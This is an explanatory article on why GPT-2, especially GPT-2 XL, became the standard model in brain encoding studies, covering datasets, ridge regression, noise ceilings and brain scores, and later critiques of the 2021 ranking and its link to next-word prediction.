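# GPT-2 as a standard model in brain encoding studies: why it predicts neural responses and what comparisons of model size show

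## How an encoding study works, and what GPT-2 is

A brain encoding study tests how well the internal activity of a language model predicts the brain activity of a person who reads or hears the same text. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. To do this, it computes a long list of numbers for each word at each stage of processing. Researchers record a person's brain activity during a story or a set of sentences, run the same words through the model, and fit a regression that predicts the recording from the model's numbers. They then test the regression on text they did not use to fit it. If it predicts the new recordings well, the model's numbers contain some information about the brain's response.

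GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has been the usual model for encoding studies since 2021, especially its largest version, GPT-2 XL. It became the usual choice after *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) ranked GPT-2 XL first among 43 models, with scores close to 100% on two of three datasets. That percentage is easy to misread without knowing how it is calculated.

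An encoding model is the regression together with the features that go into it, and the method is not specific to language. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial from 2025, treats each set of features as a hypothesis about what a part of the brain represents. For a film, the features can be the amount of motion in each part of the screen or the categories of the objects in the scene. With a language model the hypothesis is much vaguer, since the features are hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. Those numbers reflect many things, and a good prediction doesn't show which of them were responsible for it.

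### The recordings

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, about every two seconds, and the signal trails the neural activity by several seconds. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain and tracks changes over milliseconds. Researchers use it in patients who already have electrodes in place for medical reasons, usually epilepsy, so doctors decide where the electrodes go.

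The 2021 comparison used three older datasets, which later studies often reused. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed all three and gives the fullest description of them.

| Dataset | Recording | Material | People | Measurements | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI | Short passages, read one sentence at a time | 10 | 627 sentences | 13,553 voxels |
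| Fedorenko2016 | ECoG | Unconnected eight-word sentences, read one word at a time | 5 | 416 words | 97 electrodes |
| Blank2014 | fMRI | Eight stories of about five minutes, heard | 5 | 1,317 scans | 60 brain regions |

Pereira2018 combines two experiments, one with 384 sentences and one with 243, and some people took part in both. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second pause. Participants read every sentence three times, and the dataset averages these readings into one response per sentence and voxel. This repetition makes Pereira2018 the most reliable of the three datasets, and Schrimpf and colleagues gave it the most weight. In Blank2014, each person heard a story only once, but the dataset averages the signal over all the voxels in a region, which removes some of the noise.

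All three cover only the language network, the frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language. The exact position of these areas varies from person to person, so each participant also read sentences and strings of nonwords in a separate task. The researchers kept the voxels or electrodes that responded more strongly to the sentences than to the nonwords.

These datasets are small. Fedorenko2016 has 52 sentences. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used data from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, or about 33,000 time points per voxel. This difference matters a good deal once there are thousands of features.

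### From the text to one vector per measurement

The researchers first split the stimulus text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input. A model like GPT-2 has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. The hidden state depends on the preceding tokens, so "bank" has one hidden state after "river" and another after "savings". Older static word embeddings such as GloVe, a common baseline, give "bank" the same numbers in every context. The length of the hidden state, called the model's width, sets how many features the regression receives.

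The experimenter chooses how much preceding text the model gets. For Pereira2018, Hadidi and colleagues fed in everything from the start of the passage to the end of the current sentence. For Fedorenko2016 they used the earlier words of the same sentence, and for Blank2014 the story so far, up to 512 tokens. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues had accidentally included sentences from other passages on the same topic in the context for Pereira2018, an error that the re-analysis corrected. Antonello and colleagues let the context grow to 512 tokens, cut it back to the latest 256, and let it grow again, because the older practice of running the model afresh on a fixed stretch of text for every word was too slow for the larger models they wanted to test.

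The next step is to align the hidden states with the recording. This is fairly easy with ECoG, because it records brain activity fast enough to give each word its own response. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, demonstrate the usual method on nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of just over 5,000 words. For each word, they took a vector of 1,600 numbers from the middle layer of GPT-2 XL. They also took each electrode's signal from two seconds before the start of the word to two seconds after it, and fitted a separate regression for every electrode and every time lag in that window. For each electrode, this gives a curve showing when, relative to the word, its activity is most predictable.

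An fMRI measurement covers several words, so the experimenter must first reduce several hidden states to one. Schrimpf and colleagues kept the hidden state of the last token. In GPT-2 this state can draw on the whole sentence before it, although in Pereira2018 the last token is always a full stop. Other studies take the mean or the sum over the tokens. For continuous stories, Antonello and colleagues interpolated between words, giving each scan a weighted combination of the vectors of the words around it. The weights follow the Lanczos filter, a standard signal-processing formula.

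Researchers also have to correct for the slow blood response. In Blank2014, they pair each scan with the text from four seconds earlier. Antonello and colleagues gave the regression four copies of the features, from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds before the scan, and the fit determines how much each delay counts in each voxel. This works better for voxels whose responses rise at different speeds, but it increases GPT-2 XL's 1,600 features to 6,400. *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia*, an fMRI study from 2026, still uses this approach, with four delays spanning about eight seconds.

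### The regression

Call the response of one voxel at measurement $i$ $y_i$, and the vector of features for that measurement $x_i$. The encoding model predicts the response as a weighted sum of the features, $\hat y_i = x_i^\top w$, with a separate set of weights $w$ for every voxel, electrode or region. Most studies find the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - x_i^\top w\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} w_j^2 .$$

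The first term is the error on the training data. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. With the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the responses in a vector $y$, and $\lambda$ above zero, the solution is

$$\hat w = \left(X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares. When there are more features than measurements, this method can fit the training responses exactly, including their noise, and weights fitted to noise predict new responses badly. The larger Pereira2018 experiment has this problem, because training on four fifths of its 384 sentences provides about 307 sentences for 1,600 features from GPT-2 XL. Schrimpf and colleagues nevertheless used ordinary least squares. Hadidi and colleagues used it only to reproduce the 2021 results, and found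 that ridge regression raised GPT-2 XL's scores when they held out whole passages, sentences or stories.

The best $\lambda$ depends on how noisy a voxel is, so researchers commonly choose one for each voxel, as *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* does. They must choose it using only the training data. Hadidi and colleagues split the training data again, tried values up to $2^{19}$ on the inner split, and only then evaluated the model with the best value on the test data. When they combined a few simple features with thousands from a language model, they used banded ridge regression, which has a separate penalty for each group of features. A single penalty can give the small group too little weight.

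### Scoring on held-out data

Schrimpf and colleagues fitted the regression on 80% of the stimuli, predicted the responses to the other 20%, and repeated this five times with a different fifth held out. The score for a voxel was the Pearson correlation $r$ between the predicted and the measured responses. A correlation ignores errors of scale: predictions that are all half the proper size can still earn a perfect 1. Some studies report a share of variance, which is less forgiving. The version in Hadidi and colleagues compares two totals of squared error on the test data: $E_{\text{model}}$, from the predictions of the encoding model, and $E_{\text{mean}}$, from guessing the mean training response every time. The score is

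$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{mean}}} .$$

A regression scores zero if it predicts as well as the constant guess, and below zero if it predicts worse. "Encoding performance" can refer to either measure.

A shuffled split holds out scattered sentences and leaves their neighbours from the same passage in the training set, while a contiguous split holds out whole passages or stories. The 2021 comparison used shuffled splits, which later re-analyses found had inflated its scores.

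Each layer of the language model gets its own score, and studies usually report the best one. For GPT-2 XL, that is the highest of 48 somewhat noisy scores, which slightly inflates the result if the same test data are used both to choose the layer and to score it. The effect seems small in practice. Hadidi and colleagues chose layers on the test data to stay comparable with the 2021 results, then repeated the choice on separate validation data and got nearly identical results. Zada and colleagues used the middle layer instead of searching for the best one.

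The last step combines thousands of voxel scores into one number. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) took the median across each person's language-network voxels, then the median across people. Antonello and colleagues averaged over the whole cortex, including large areas that have little to do with language, so raw correlations from the two studies cannot be compared directly.

### The noise ceiling

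Even a perfect model of how the brain responds to language would not reach a correlation of 1, because a person's response to the same sentence varies from one time to the next. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach on a given recording.

Where participants heard the same story several times, the estimate follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the part of a voxel's response that repeats has variance $SP$ (signal power), and the part that changes from one hearing to the next has variance $NP$ (noise power). Averaging over $N$ hearings leaves the signal as it was and shrinks the noise to $NP/N$. An ideal model predicts the signal exactly and the noise not at all, so its correlation with the averaged recording is

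$$CC_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{NP}{SP}}} .$$

If the noise is nine times as strong as the signal, the ceiling is about 0.32 for a single hearing and about 0.73 for the average of ten. Antonello and colleagues computed the ceiling this way from a test story that each participant heard ten times. Dividing a model's correlation by $CC_{\max}$ gives the normalised score. In very noisy voxels this score can exceed 1 by chance, so the researchers raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25.

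Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling by predicting one participant's responses from the recordings of the other participants, with the same kind of regression that they used for the language models. They repeated this with groups of different sizes and extrapolated to an infinitely large group. This ceiling leaves out any part of the response that is reliable in one person but absent in everyone else. Two of the datasets also have only five participants, which is little data for the extrapolation.

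The ceilings they arrived at were 0.32 for Pereira2018, 0.17 for Fedorenko2016 and 0.20 for Blank2014. They divided each model's correlation by the ceiling of the dataset and called the result the brain score:

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{r}{\text{ceiling}} .$$

A brain score of 100% on Pereira2018 is a raw correlation of about 0.32. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a linear prediction accounts for, so a model with a perfect score accounts for $0.32^2$, or roughly a tenth, of the variance in the recorded responses. On Fedorenko2016, a perfect score is a correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variance. On Blank2014, where a perfect score is a correlation of 0.20, GPT-2 XL scored 32%. That is a correlation of $0.32 \times 0.20$, or about 0.06, which accounts for 0.4% of the variance.

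The brain score is a ratio of correlations, so scores in the middle of the range are higher than they would be as shares of the explainable variance. The two measures agree at 100%. But with a ceiling correlation of 0.20, a model can explain at most 4% of the variance, and a brain score of 32% means it explains about 0.4%, or a tenth of what it could have explained.

An error in the ceiling directly changes the score. If the ceiling for Blank2014 had been 0.25, the same correlation would have given GPT-2 XL a score of about 26%. The order of the models within a dataset would not change, since their correlations are all divided by the same ceiling, but the claim that a model explains nearly everything it could depends on the ceiling being right. Schrimpf and colleagues noted that their ceilings were low compared with 0.82 for recordings from single cells in the monkey visual system.

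### GPT-2

GPT-2 is a transformer, a neural network whose layers update each token's hidden state with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. The name for this mixing is attention. OpenAI trained the model on a single task, which was to predict the next token from the tokens before it. In the notation of Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, the probability of a text $x$ made of the symbols $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is a product of such predictions:

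$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) .$$

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of slightly over 8 million documents totaling 40 gigabytes. They collected pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users, to get pages that people had found worthwhile. They left out Wikipedia because many tests of language models use its text.

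GPT-2 uses a mask to block attention to later tokens, so its prediction at each position uses only the tokens up to that point, according to *GPT-2*, Hugging Face's description of the downloadable model. BERT, another transformer from the same period, uses the words on both sides. GPT-2's restriction is convenient for an encoding study because the hidden state for a word contains no information from words the listener has yet to hear.

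GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Attention alone has no built-in measure of a token's position, so the model learns a vector for each of the 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) used linear regression to predict position numbers from these vectors. It recovered GPT-2's first 512 positions with an average error of about one place, compared with 34 places for BERT. The test used the vectors at the input, and later layers may transform them. But an encoding model is also a linear regression, so it may be able to use a word's place in the passage as well as its meaning.

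Two measures describe how well a language model predicts text. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, $-\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$. It is near zero for a word the model was almost sure of and grows as the word becomes less likely. Perplexity summarises a whole text of $T$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

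A model that always spread its probability evenly over twenty candidates, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Published values for the same model can differ because studies measure perplexity in different ways. Schrimpf and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and trained a new linear output stage on its hidden states, instead of using the model's own predictions. This gave worse perplexities than the standard ones.

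OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. Radford and colleagues measured the perplexities below on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, without training the models further.

| Version | Layers | Width | Parameters | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 124 million | 29.41 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million | 22.76 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million | 19.93 |
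| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion | 18.34 |

A model's size is its total number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, that total grows about twelvefold, while the width, and therefore the number of features in the regression, roughly doubles. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 in February 2019, when only the smallest version was available for download. OpenAI released the largest about nine months later.

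The parameter counts in the table come from the model descriptions, including Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, Microsoft's *gpt2-large* and Hugging Face's *GPT-2 XL*. Radford and colleagues (2019) originally listed 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI later acknowledged an error in its original counts, so "GPT-2 117M" and "GPT-2 124M" are the same model. Radford and colleagues also used the name GPT-2 only for the largest version, but in later work "GPT-2" without a suffix often means the smallest.

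## 2018 to 2021: the comparisons that put GPT-2 XL first

Encoding studies of language used static word embeddings before they used language models. A static embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from which words tend to occur near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar meanings get similar lists. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, a late example from 2020, used word2vec, a popular embedding with 300 numbers per word. Nineteen people listened to stories from The Moth Radio Hour, an American storytelling programme, and a regression predicted the activity of 59,421 voxels from the numbers for the words they heard.

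Static embeddings were more practical than earlier features because they cover tens of thousands of words, including abstract ones. Some researchers had previously asked people to rate words on questions such as whether the thing named can move, which suits little besides concrete nouns.

The Pereira2018 recordings come from a project built on this kind of embedding. In *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) predicted embeddings from brain responses, the reverse of an encoding study. For each participant, they trained a regression on responses to 180 single concepts and then applied it to responses to whole sentences. They represented each sentence by the average of the GloVe vectors for its content words, which discards word order. Given two sentences and their brain responses, the regression paired them correctly more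 often than chance for every participant, even when both sentences came from the same passage. The recordings that later became the main test of GPT-2 XL therefore contain a good deal of information about which words are in a sentence, regardless of their order.

### Recurrent networks add context

An encoding model with a static embedding predicts the same response to a word wherever it occurs. In 2018, Jain and Huth's *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI* tested whether adding context would improve predictions. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), then the standard kind of recurrent network for language modeling. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state after each word. They trained the LSTM to predict the next word in over 20 million words of Reddit comments, which they chose because the style was close to that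 of spoken stories.

Six people listened to 11 stories from The Moth Radio Hour, a little over two hours in all. The baseline was the best embedding then in use for such data, with 985 numbers per word. Jain and Huth also gave each of the LSTM's three layers 985 numbers so that both regressions had the same number of features, a control that many later model comparisons lack. Jain and Huth varied how many preceding words the LSTM saw, from none to 19, and tested every combination of layer and context length on a ten-minute story not used for fitting.

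The LSTM beat the static embedding in nearly every combination. Encoding performance rose as the network was given more context and levelled off after 10 to 15 words. But some of the gain didn't come from context. The first layer beat the embedding even when it was given only the current word, so training had also produced better vectors for single words.

Jain and Huth separated these effects with two further experiments. In one, they put random words in front of each word of the story. Encoding performance fell, in most cases below that of the static embedding, although the first layer stayed above it. In the other, they took the hidden state from a different occurrence of the same word, so "dog" had a natural context but the wrong one. This also made the predictions worse. The hidden states must therefore contain some information about the preceding part of the story, beyond the identity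 of the current word.

Jain and Huth also noticed, in an observation that became important later, that longer context improved the LSTM's next-word predictions in much the same way as it improved encoding performance. They concluded that "better LMs yield better encoding models". The evidence for this was fairly weak, since it came from one network given more or less context. Extra context helps a network guess the next word, and it also puts more of the story into the hidden state, so both measures could improve together even if the ability to predict had no special connection to the brain.

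### BERT and its contemporaries

Brain encoding studies began using transformers in 2019. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) studied two transformers, BERT and Transformer-XL, as well as the recurrent network ELMo and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which combines word vectors by a form of averaging. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in the scanner for 45 minutes, one word every half second.

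Toneva and Wehbe had no repeated readings of the chapter to average into a low-noise test recording, so they scored the regressions with a matching task. They compared 20 consecutive scans from a small patch of cortex with the prediction for that stretch of text and the prediction for another stretch. The score was the share of cases in which the correct prediction was closer, so guessing would give 50%.

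This study also found that vectors summarising the last ten words predicted areas that, according to earlier experiments, respond to connected text but not to isolated words. The vector for the latest word alone mostly predicted areas that respond to both. The networks' middle layers predicted brain activity best once the context was longer than 15 words. Only Transformer-XL, which was designed for long texts, kept improving as the context grew.

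Toneva and Wehbe also altered BERT by replacing the learned attention in one layer at a time with a plain average over all the tokens. They expected this to worsen its predictions of brain activity. It did in the deep layers, but in the first half of the network it improved them for contexts of up to 25 words. The altered versions also did better than the original BERT on 8 of 13 tests of subject-verb agreement and related grammar, although no single version did better on all eight. This is an early case where a change to a language model, found through a comparison with brain activity, also helped on a language task.

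They changed one thing at a time within a single network, either the layer, the amount of context or the attention. They did not rank the four networks, because they argued that each network probably organises its information in its own way, which makes comparing layers across networks misleading. They also warned against a common error in brain imaging, inferring a particular mental process from activity in an area that may take part in several.

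### Forty-three models on the same data

Schrimpf and colleagues, whose study first appeared as a preprint in June 2020, made the kind of comparison that Toneva and Wehbe had avoided. Their reason came from research on vision, where hundreds of artificial networks have been compared. The networks that recognise objects more accurately also tend to predict activity in the visual system better and to make more humanlike errors. Schrimpf and colleagues argued that such a trend is more informative than the fit of any single model. Every model is wrong in some respects, but if fit varies with a property across many models, that property is a candidate explanation. Earlier language studies could not reveal such a trend because they had tested only one model or a few, usually on one dataset.

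Anyone could download the 43 models, and 38 of them were transformers. Hadidi and colleagues counted 29 bidirectional transformers, like BERT, and nine unidirectional ones, like GPT-2. The other five models were three static embeddings, including GloVe and word2vec, and two recurrent networks. The models differed in size, width, training text, vocabulary and training task all at once. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged that retraining many models from scratch would have allowed cleaner comparisons, but said the cost was prohibitive.

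They ran every model on all three neural datasets, using the regression and noise ceilings described above. GPT-2 XL performed best overall, with brain scores close to 100% on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016. They reported that earlier models had typically reached at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. GloVe did poorly on all three datasets. Transformers generally beat recurrent networks and embeddings, and larger models generally beat smaller ones.

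The models predicted Blank2014 less well, although GPT-2 XL's score of 32% was among the highest on that dataset. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that stories need context over longer stretches than these models could use well. The claim of near-perfect prediction applied only to short passages and single sentences, not to stories, which were the most natural of the three materials.

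A model that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. Across the 43 models, scores on the two experiments in Pereira2018 correlated at 0.94, the least surprising of the correlations because the two experiments used the same procedure and shared some participants. Scores on Pereira2018 correlated at 0.63 with scores on Blank2014 and at 0.50 with scores on Fedorenko2016, which means that scores on one of that last pair account for a quarter of the variation in scores on the other. Schrimpf and colleagues took the overall consistency as evidence that the scores did not depend on quirks of one dataset.

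Schrimpf and colleagues also reported that the intermediate layers of GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses best, which would agree with Toneva and Wehbe, but the layer scores they published with their code cast some doubt on this. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) noted that for Pereira2018 those scores were highest in the early and late layers and lowest in between, unlike the figure in Schrimpf and colleagues' article. They could not explain the difference.

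### Next-word prediction, other tasks and reading times

The most influential result came from comparing brain scores with performance on language tasks. Schrimpf and colleagues measured next-word prediction by each model's perplexity on WikiText-2, using the new linear output stage described above. Models with lower perplexity tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of $r = 0.44$ averaged over the datasets. The correlation was significant for Pereira2018 and Blank2014 individually, but not for Fedorenko2016.

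This correlation is moderate. Its square is 0.19, so next-word prediction accounted for about a fifth of the variation in brain scores, and the rest came from noise or other differences between the models. Schrimpf and colleagues said the correlation also held within each class of model, in reply to the concern that it might only reflect the gap between weak static embeddings and strong transformers. The within-class result is a real test for the transformers but hardly one for the other classes, which had only three embeddings and two recurrent networks, since any two points lie on a straight line.

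For comparison, the researchers used tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests in which models judge, among other things, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean nearly the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on these tasks did not correlate with brain scores, either individually or combined. The difference between next-word prediction and the GLUE tasks was highly reliable when the researchers resampled the scores 1,000 times.

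For GLUE too, the researchers froze the models and trained only a linear stage on top. This measures how easily a linear readout can extract the answer from a model's existing hidden states. A model might do badly on this test but well after further training on the task, so the absence of a correlation is weaker evidence about understanding in general than it may seem.

Schrimpf and colleagues then added a measure of behavior, using an existing dataset of how long 179 people spent on each word of a story. The participants read on a screen, revealing one word at a time at their own pace. People slow down where a text is hard to process. Reading times are also much more reliable than the brain recordings, with a ceiling of 0.76 compared with 0.32 for the best neural dataset. A regression on the last layer of GPT-2 XL predicted reading times with accuracy close to that ceiling, as did one on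 the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT.

The three measures were correlated. Models with higher brain scores predicted reading times better ($r = 0.65$), and so did models with lower perplexity ($r = 0.67$). The second correlation agrees with earlier reading studies that used other language models, and it is noticeably stronger than the one between next-word prediction and brain scores. The reading times come from ten stories, including all eight from Blank2014, one of the neural datasets.

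### Untrained models

The researchers repeated the analysis on all 43 networks with their random starting weights, before any training, and called the result surprising. They still fitted the regression to the brain data, but the features it used came from networks that had learned nothing from text. Untrained GPT-2 XL had an average brain score of about 51% over the three datasets, which they described as only about 20% lower than the trained version.

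Training improved brain scores by 53% on average across all the models, with the largest benefit on Pereira2018. On Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014, training sometimes made no difference, and it lowered some models' scores. Untrained and trained scores had a correlation of 0.74, so models that did well before training tended to do well after it.

The number of features in GPT-2 XL does not by itself explain its high score. A regression on 1,600 features might predict neural responses well whatever the features are, so Schrimpf and colleagues tested random vectors of the same width as GPT-2 XL's hidden states. Each word had the same vector in every context. These vectors scored below 15% on average.

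The researchers also checked that the training and test sentences had few word sequences in common, so the regression could not have succeeded by recognising repeated phrases. They also used a method without regression. For every pair of stimuli, they measured the difference between the two brain responses and the difference between the model's two hidden states, then compared the two sets of differences. The untrained models did well by this measure too.

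The random vectors are a weaker control than they seem, because untrained GPT-2 XL differs from them in at least two ways. Its attention mixes in information from the preceding words, though arbitrarily, and its input includes a vector for each token's position in the text. Either difference could produce the gap between 15% and 51%, but only the mixing of words has much to do with how people might understand a sentence.

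### The inference about prediction

Schrimpf and colleagues drew two conclusions about the brain from these results. One was that the language system is optimised to predict upcoming words in order to extract meaning efficiently. They are more confident about this in the abstract, where they call the results evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain", than in the discussion, where they call a shared goal of prediction "an intriguing possibility".

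The idea that the brain predicts language was already popular. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* traces it to predictive coding, a theory first developed for vision, which holds that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and uses the errors to correct itself. For language, the older evidence came mostly from electrical recordings, which showed distinctive responses to unexpected words. The success of language models in encoding studies added further support. GPT-2 fits the theory only partly, however, because prediction errors change its weights during training, but in an encoding study the weights are fixed and it receives no error signal.

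Schrimpf and colleagues had two main arguments for the conclusion. First, the best-fitting model was one OpenAI had trained to predict the next word. Second, across all the models, better next-word prediction went with a better fit to the brain data, while better performance on the GLUE tasks did not. A claim about the brain requires several premises beyond these results.

The weakest premise turned out to be that the scores are sound. Hadidi and colleagues later retested two findings on the same data with stricter methods, and neither GPT-2 XL's ranking above other language models nor the scores' correlation with next-word prediction held.

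Feghhi and colleagues say that the approach also assumes that the part of the brain's response a model predicts is related to understanding language. Responses in the language network can vary for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as sentence length.

Even if both of those premises hold, the argument also requires that the correlation across models reflect prediction itself, rather than something that comes with it. Models that predict well also tend to be larger and have more layers, and Schrimpf and colleagues found that larger models fit the brain better. With 43 ready-made models that differ in many ways, nobody can hold size constant and vary only the ability to predict. The GLUE comparison helps a little by making it less likely that every kind of language skill would show the same correlation.

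The last step, inferring a similar purpose from similar features, is the hardest to defend. Next-word prediction is a demanding task that draws on grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world, which is how Schrimpf and colleagues explain why it produces such useful models. But a brain with some other goal might need the same information. A model that predicts words well would then fit the brain well even if predicting words was not the brain's goal.

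### The inference about architecture

The other conclusion was that a network's design contributes to the fit, independently of what the network learns. The main evidence was the scores of untrained networks. Schrimpf and colleagues also found that design features, such as the number of layers, predicted brain scores across models, while the size of the training dataset and of the vocabulary did not.

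They compared training a model to a child learning a language. In this analogy, the untrained network is like the brain before it learns, and the human cortex might already have a structure that makes language easy to acquire. They also compared the way engineers try out new designs and keep the successful ones to evolution, though they preferred the comparison to selective breeding.

They speculated that the useful structure may be a rough average of the words so far, which an untrained transformer computes over several lengths of text at once and which might capture the gist of a passage. To test this, they proposed averaging word embeddings over different spans and checking whether the result resembles the layers of an untrained transformer and predicts brain responses as well as those layers do.

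This inference depends heavily on the random-vector control. It holds only if the untrained network predicts brain responses because it processes language in a somewhat brain-like way, so the control has to rule out less interesting explanations. The control rules out the number of features but not position. Untrained GPT-2 XL receives position information with every token, and any brain response that drifts over the course of a passage would also reflect position.

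The two conclusions are also in tension. GPT-2 XL reached about half of the possible score before it had any training in predicting words, and on two of the three datasets training did not reliably help. If learned prediction were the main reason for the fit, training should have raised the scores on all three. Schrimpf and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the untrained models a trained output stage, and found that next-word performance then followed a pattern similar to that of the brain scores. They also pointed out that engineers had developed these architectures largely to do well at language modeling, so the goal of prediction may have shaped a network before its training begins. If so, the architecture result supports the prediction hypothesis but also makes it harder to test, because no transformer is entirely free of the influence of prediction.

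## 2021 to 2026: why laboratories kept choosing GPT-2

Two years after Schrimpf and colleagues published their ranking, Antonello and colleagues observed that most comparisons of language models with the brain still used GPT-2 or a model of similar size. By then, models more than a hundred times larger were available. GPT-2 had scientific advantages when laboratories adopted it, but later models soon shared most of them. Convenience probably did as much as those advantages to keep GPT-2 in use.

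### Scientific reasons

Many researchers cited the ranking. *Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language* (2021) used GPT-2 "because it has been shown to best encode the brain activity" that language evokes. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) called GPT-2 XL "the most brain-aligned language model". The ranking was for GPT-2 XL, but GPT-2's reputation also led researchers to choose smaller versions. *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*, a study using scalp electrodes (EEG), used GPT-2 medium and cited GPT-2's "excellent performance" across four kinds of brain recording.

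A record like that shows that GPT-2 is a reasonable choice, but it can't show that GPT-2 is better than models few people have tried. Once most laboratories use one model, most of the good results will come from it.

Another reason was that GPT-2 attends only to earlier words, just as a listener knows only what has already been said. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* cites this reason, along with GPT-2's past fit to brain data. With BERT, a researcher has to cut the text off after each word to get the same effect. This is a good reason to prefer GPT-2 to BERT, but not to the newer Llama, Qwen and Pythia models, which have the same restriction.

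GPT-2's four sizes also share one recipe and one training text, so a researcher can change the size without changing much else.

### Practical reasons

An encoding study needs a model's hidden states. Outside researchers could not extract them from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, because OpenAI offered it only as an online service and did not release its weights. They could download GPT-2 from Hugging Face and read or alter any layer. *Natural language processing models reveal neural dynamics of human conversation* used GPT-2 small partly because it gave access to hidden states "at scales that are tenable for neuronal analysis".

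The amount of computation mattered as well, especially with the older method of extracting hidden states, which runs the model again (a "forward pass") for every word. With 512 tokens of context, a 5,000-word podcast needs about 5,000 forward passes, which process roughly 2.5 million tokens in total, although the text is only a little over 5,000 tokens long.

This is practical with GPT-2. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 175 billion parameters needs more than 100 times as much as GPT-2 XL and about 1,400 times as much as GPT-2 small. Memory is also a limit. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 XL takes up about 3 gigabytes and the larger model about 350. Antonello and colleagues extracted features on machines that each had three graphics processors with 40 gigabytes apiece, and they called the older method "impractical for models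 over a certain size".

Their shortcut, the growing context, depends on the model attending only to earlier words. Later tokens can't change the hidden states of earlier ones, so researchers can reuse the computation already done on the preceding text. Antonello and colleagues could not do this with their speech models, which use sound from before and after each point, so they had to process a new window each time. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes a similar saving for models that process film clips. An earlier method took 2,800 passes per clip. Using one pass for every 149 seconds of material instead reduced the computation needed for extraction by a factor of about 350, with a small loss in performance, mainly from the missing context at the start of each window.

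Feature extraction is only part of the computation. Antonello and colleagues used roughly 200 machine-hours to extract features from all their language and speech models, and roughly 4,000 to fit the ridge regressions. Each layer's regression includes every feature at every delay, so a narrow model like GPT-2 small saves time at this stage too.

Laboratories also wanted results they could compare with earlier ones. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) introduces its use of GPT-2 XL with the words "Following prior work". *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) includes all four sizes of GPT-2 and notes that such studies commonly use them.

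But two studies that use the same model are not necessarily comparable. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) reports that four well-known studies combined the tokens for each scan in different ways and used between zero and eight delayed copies of the features. These differences can change a score as much as changing the model can.

### What researchers did with GPT-2

Tuckute and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to choose sentences that would raise or lower activity in the language network. Five people first read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner. The researchers averaged the responses across the left-hemisphere language network and the five people to get one number per sentence. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict that number from GPT-2 XL's hidden state at the sentence's last token. Layer 22 worked best, with a correlation of 0.38 on held-out sentences against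 a noise ceiling of 0.56.

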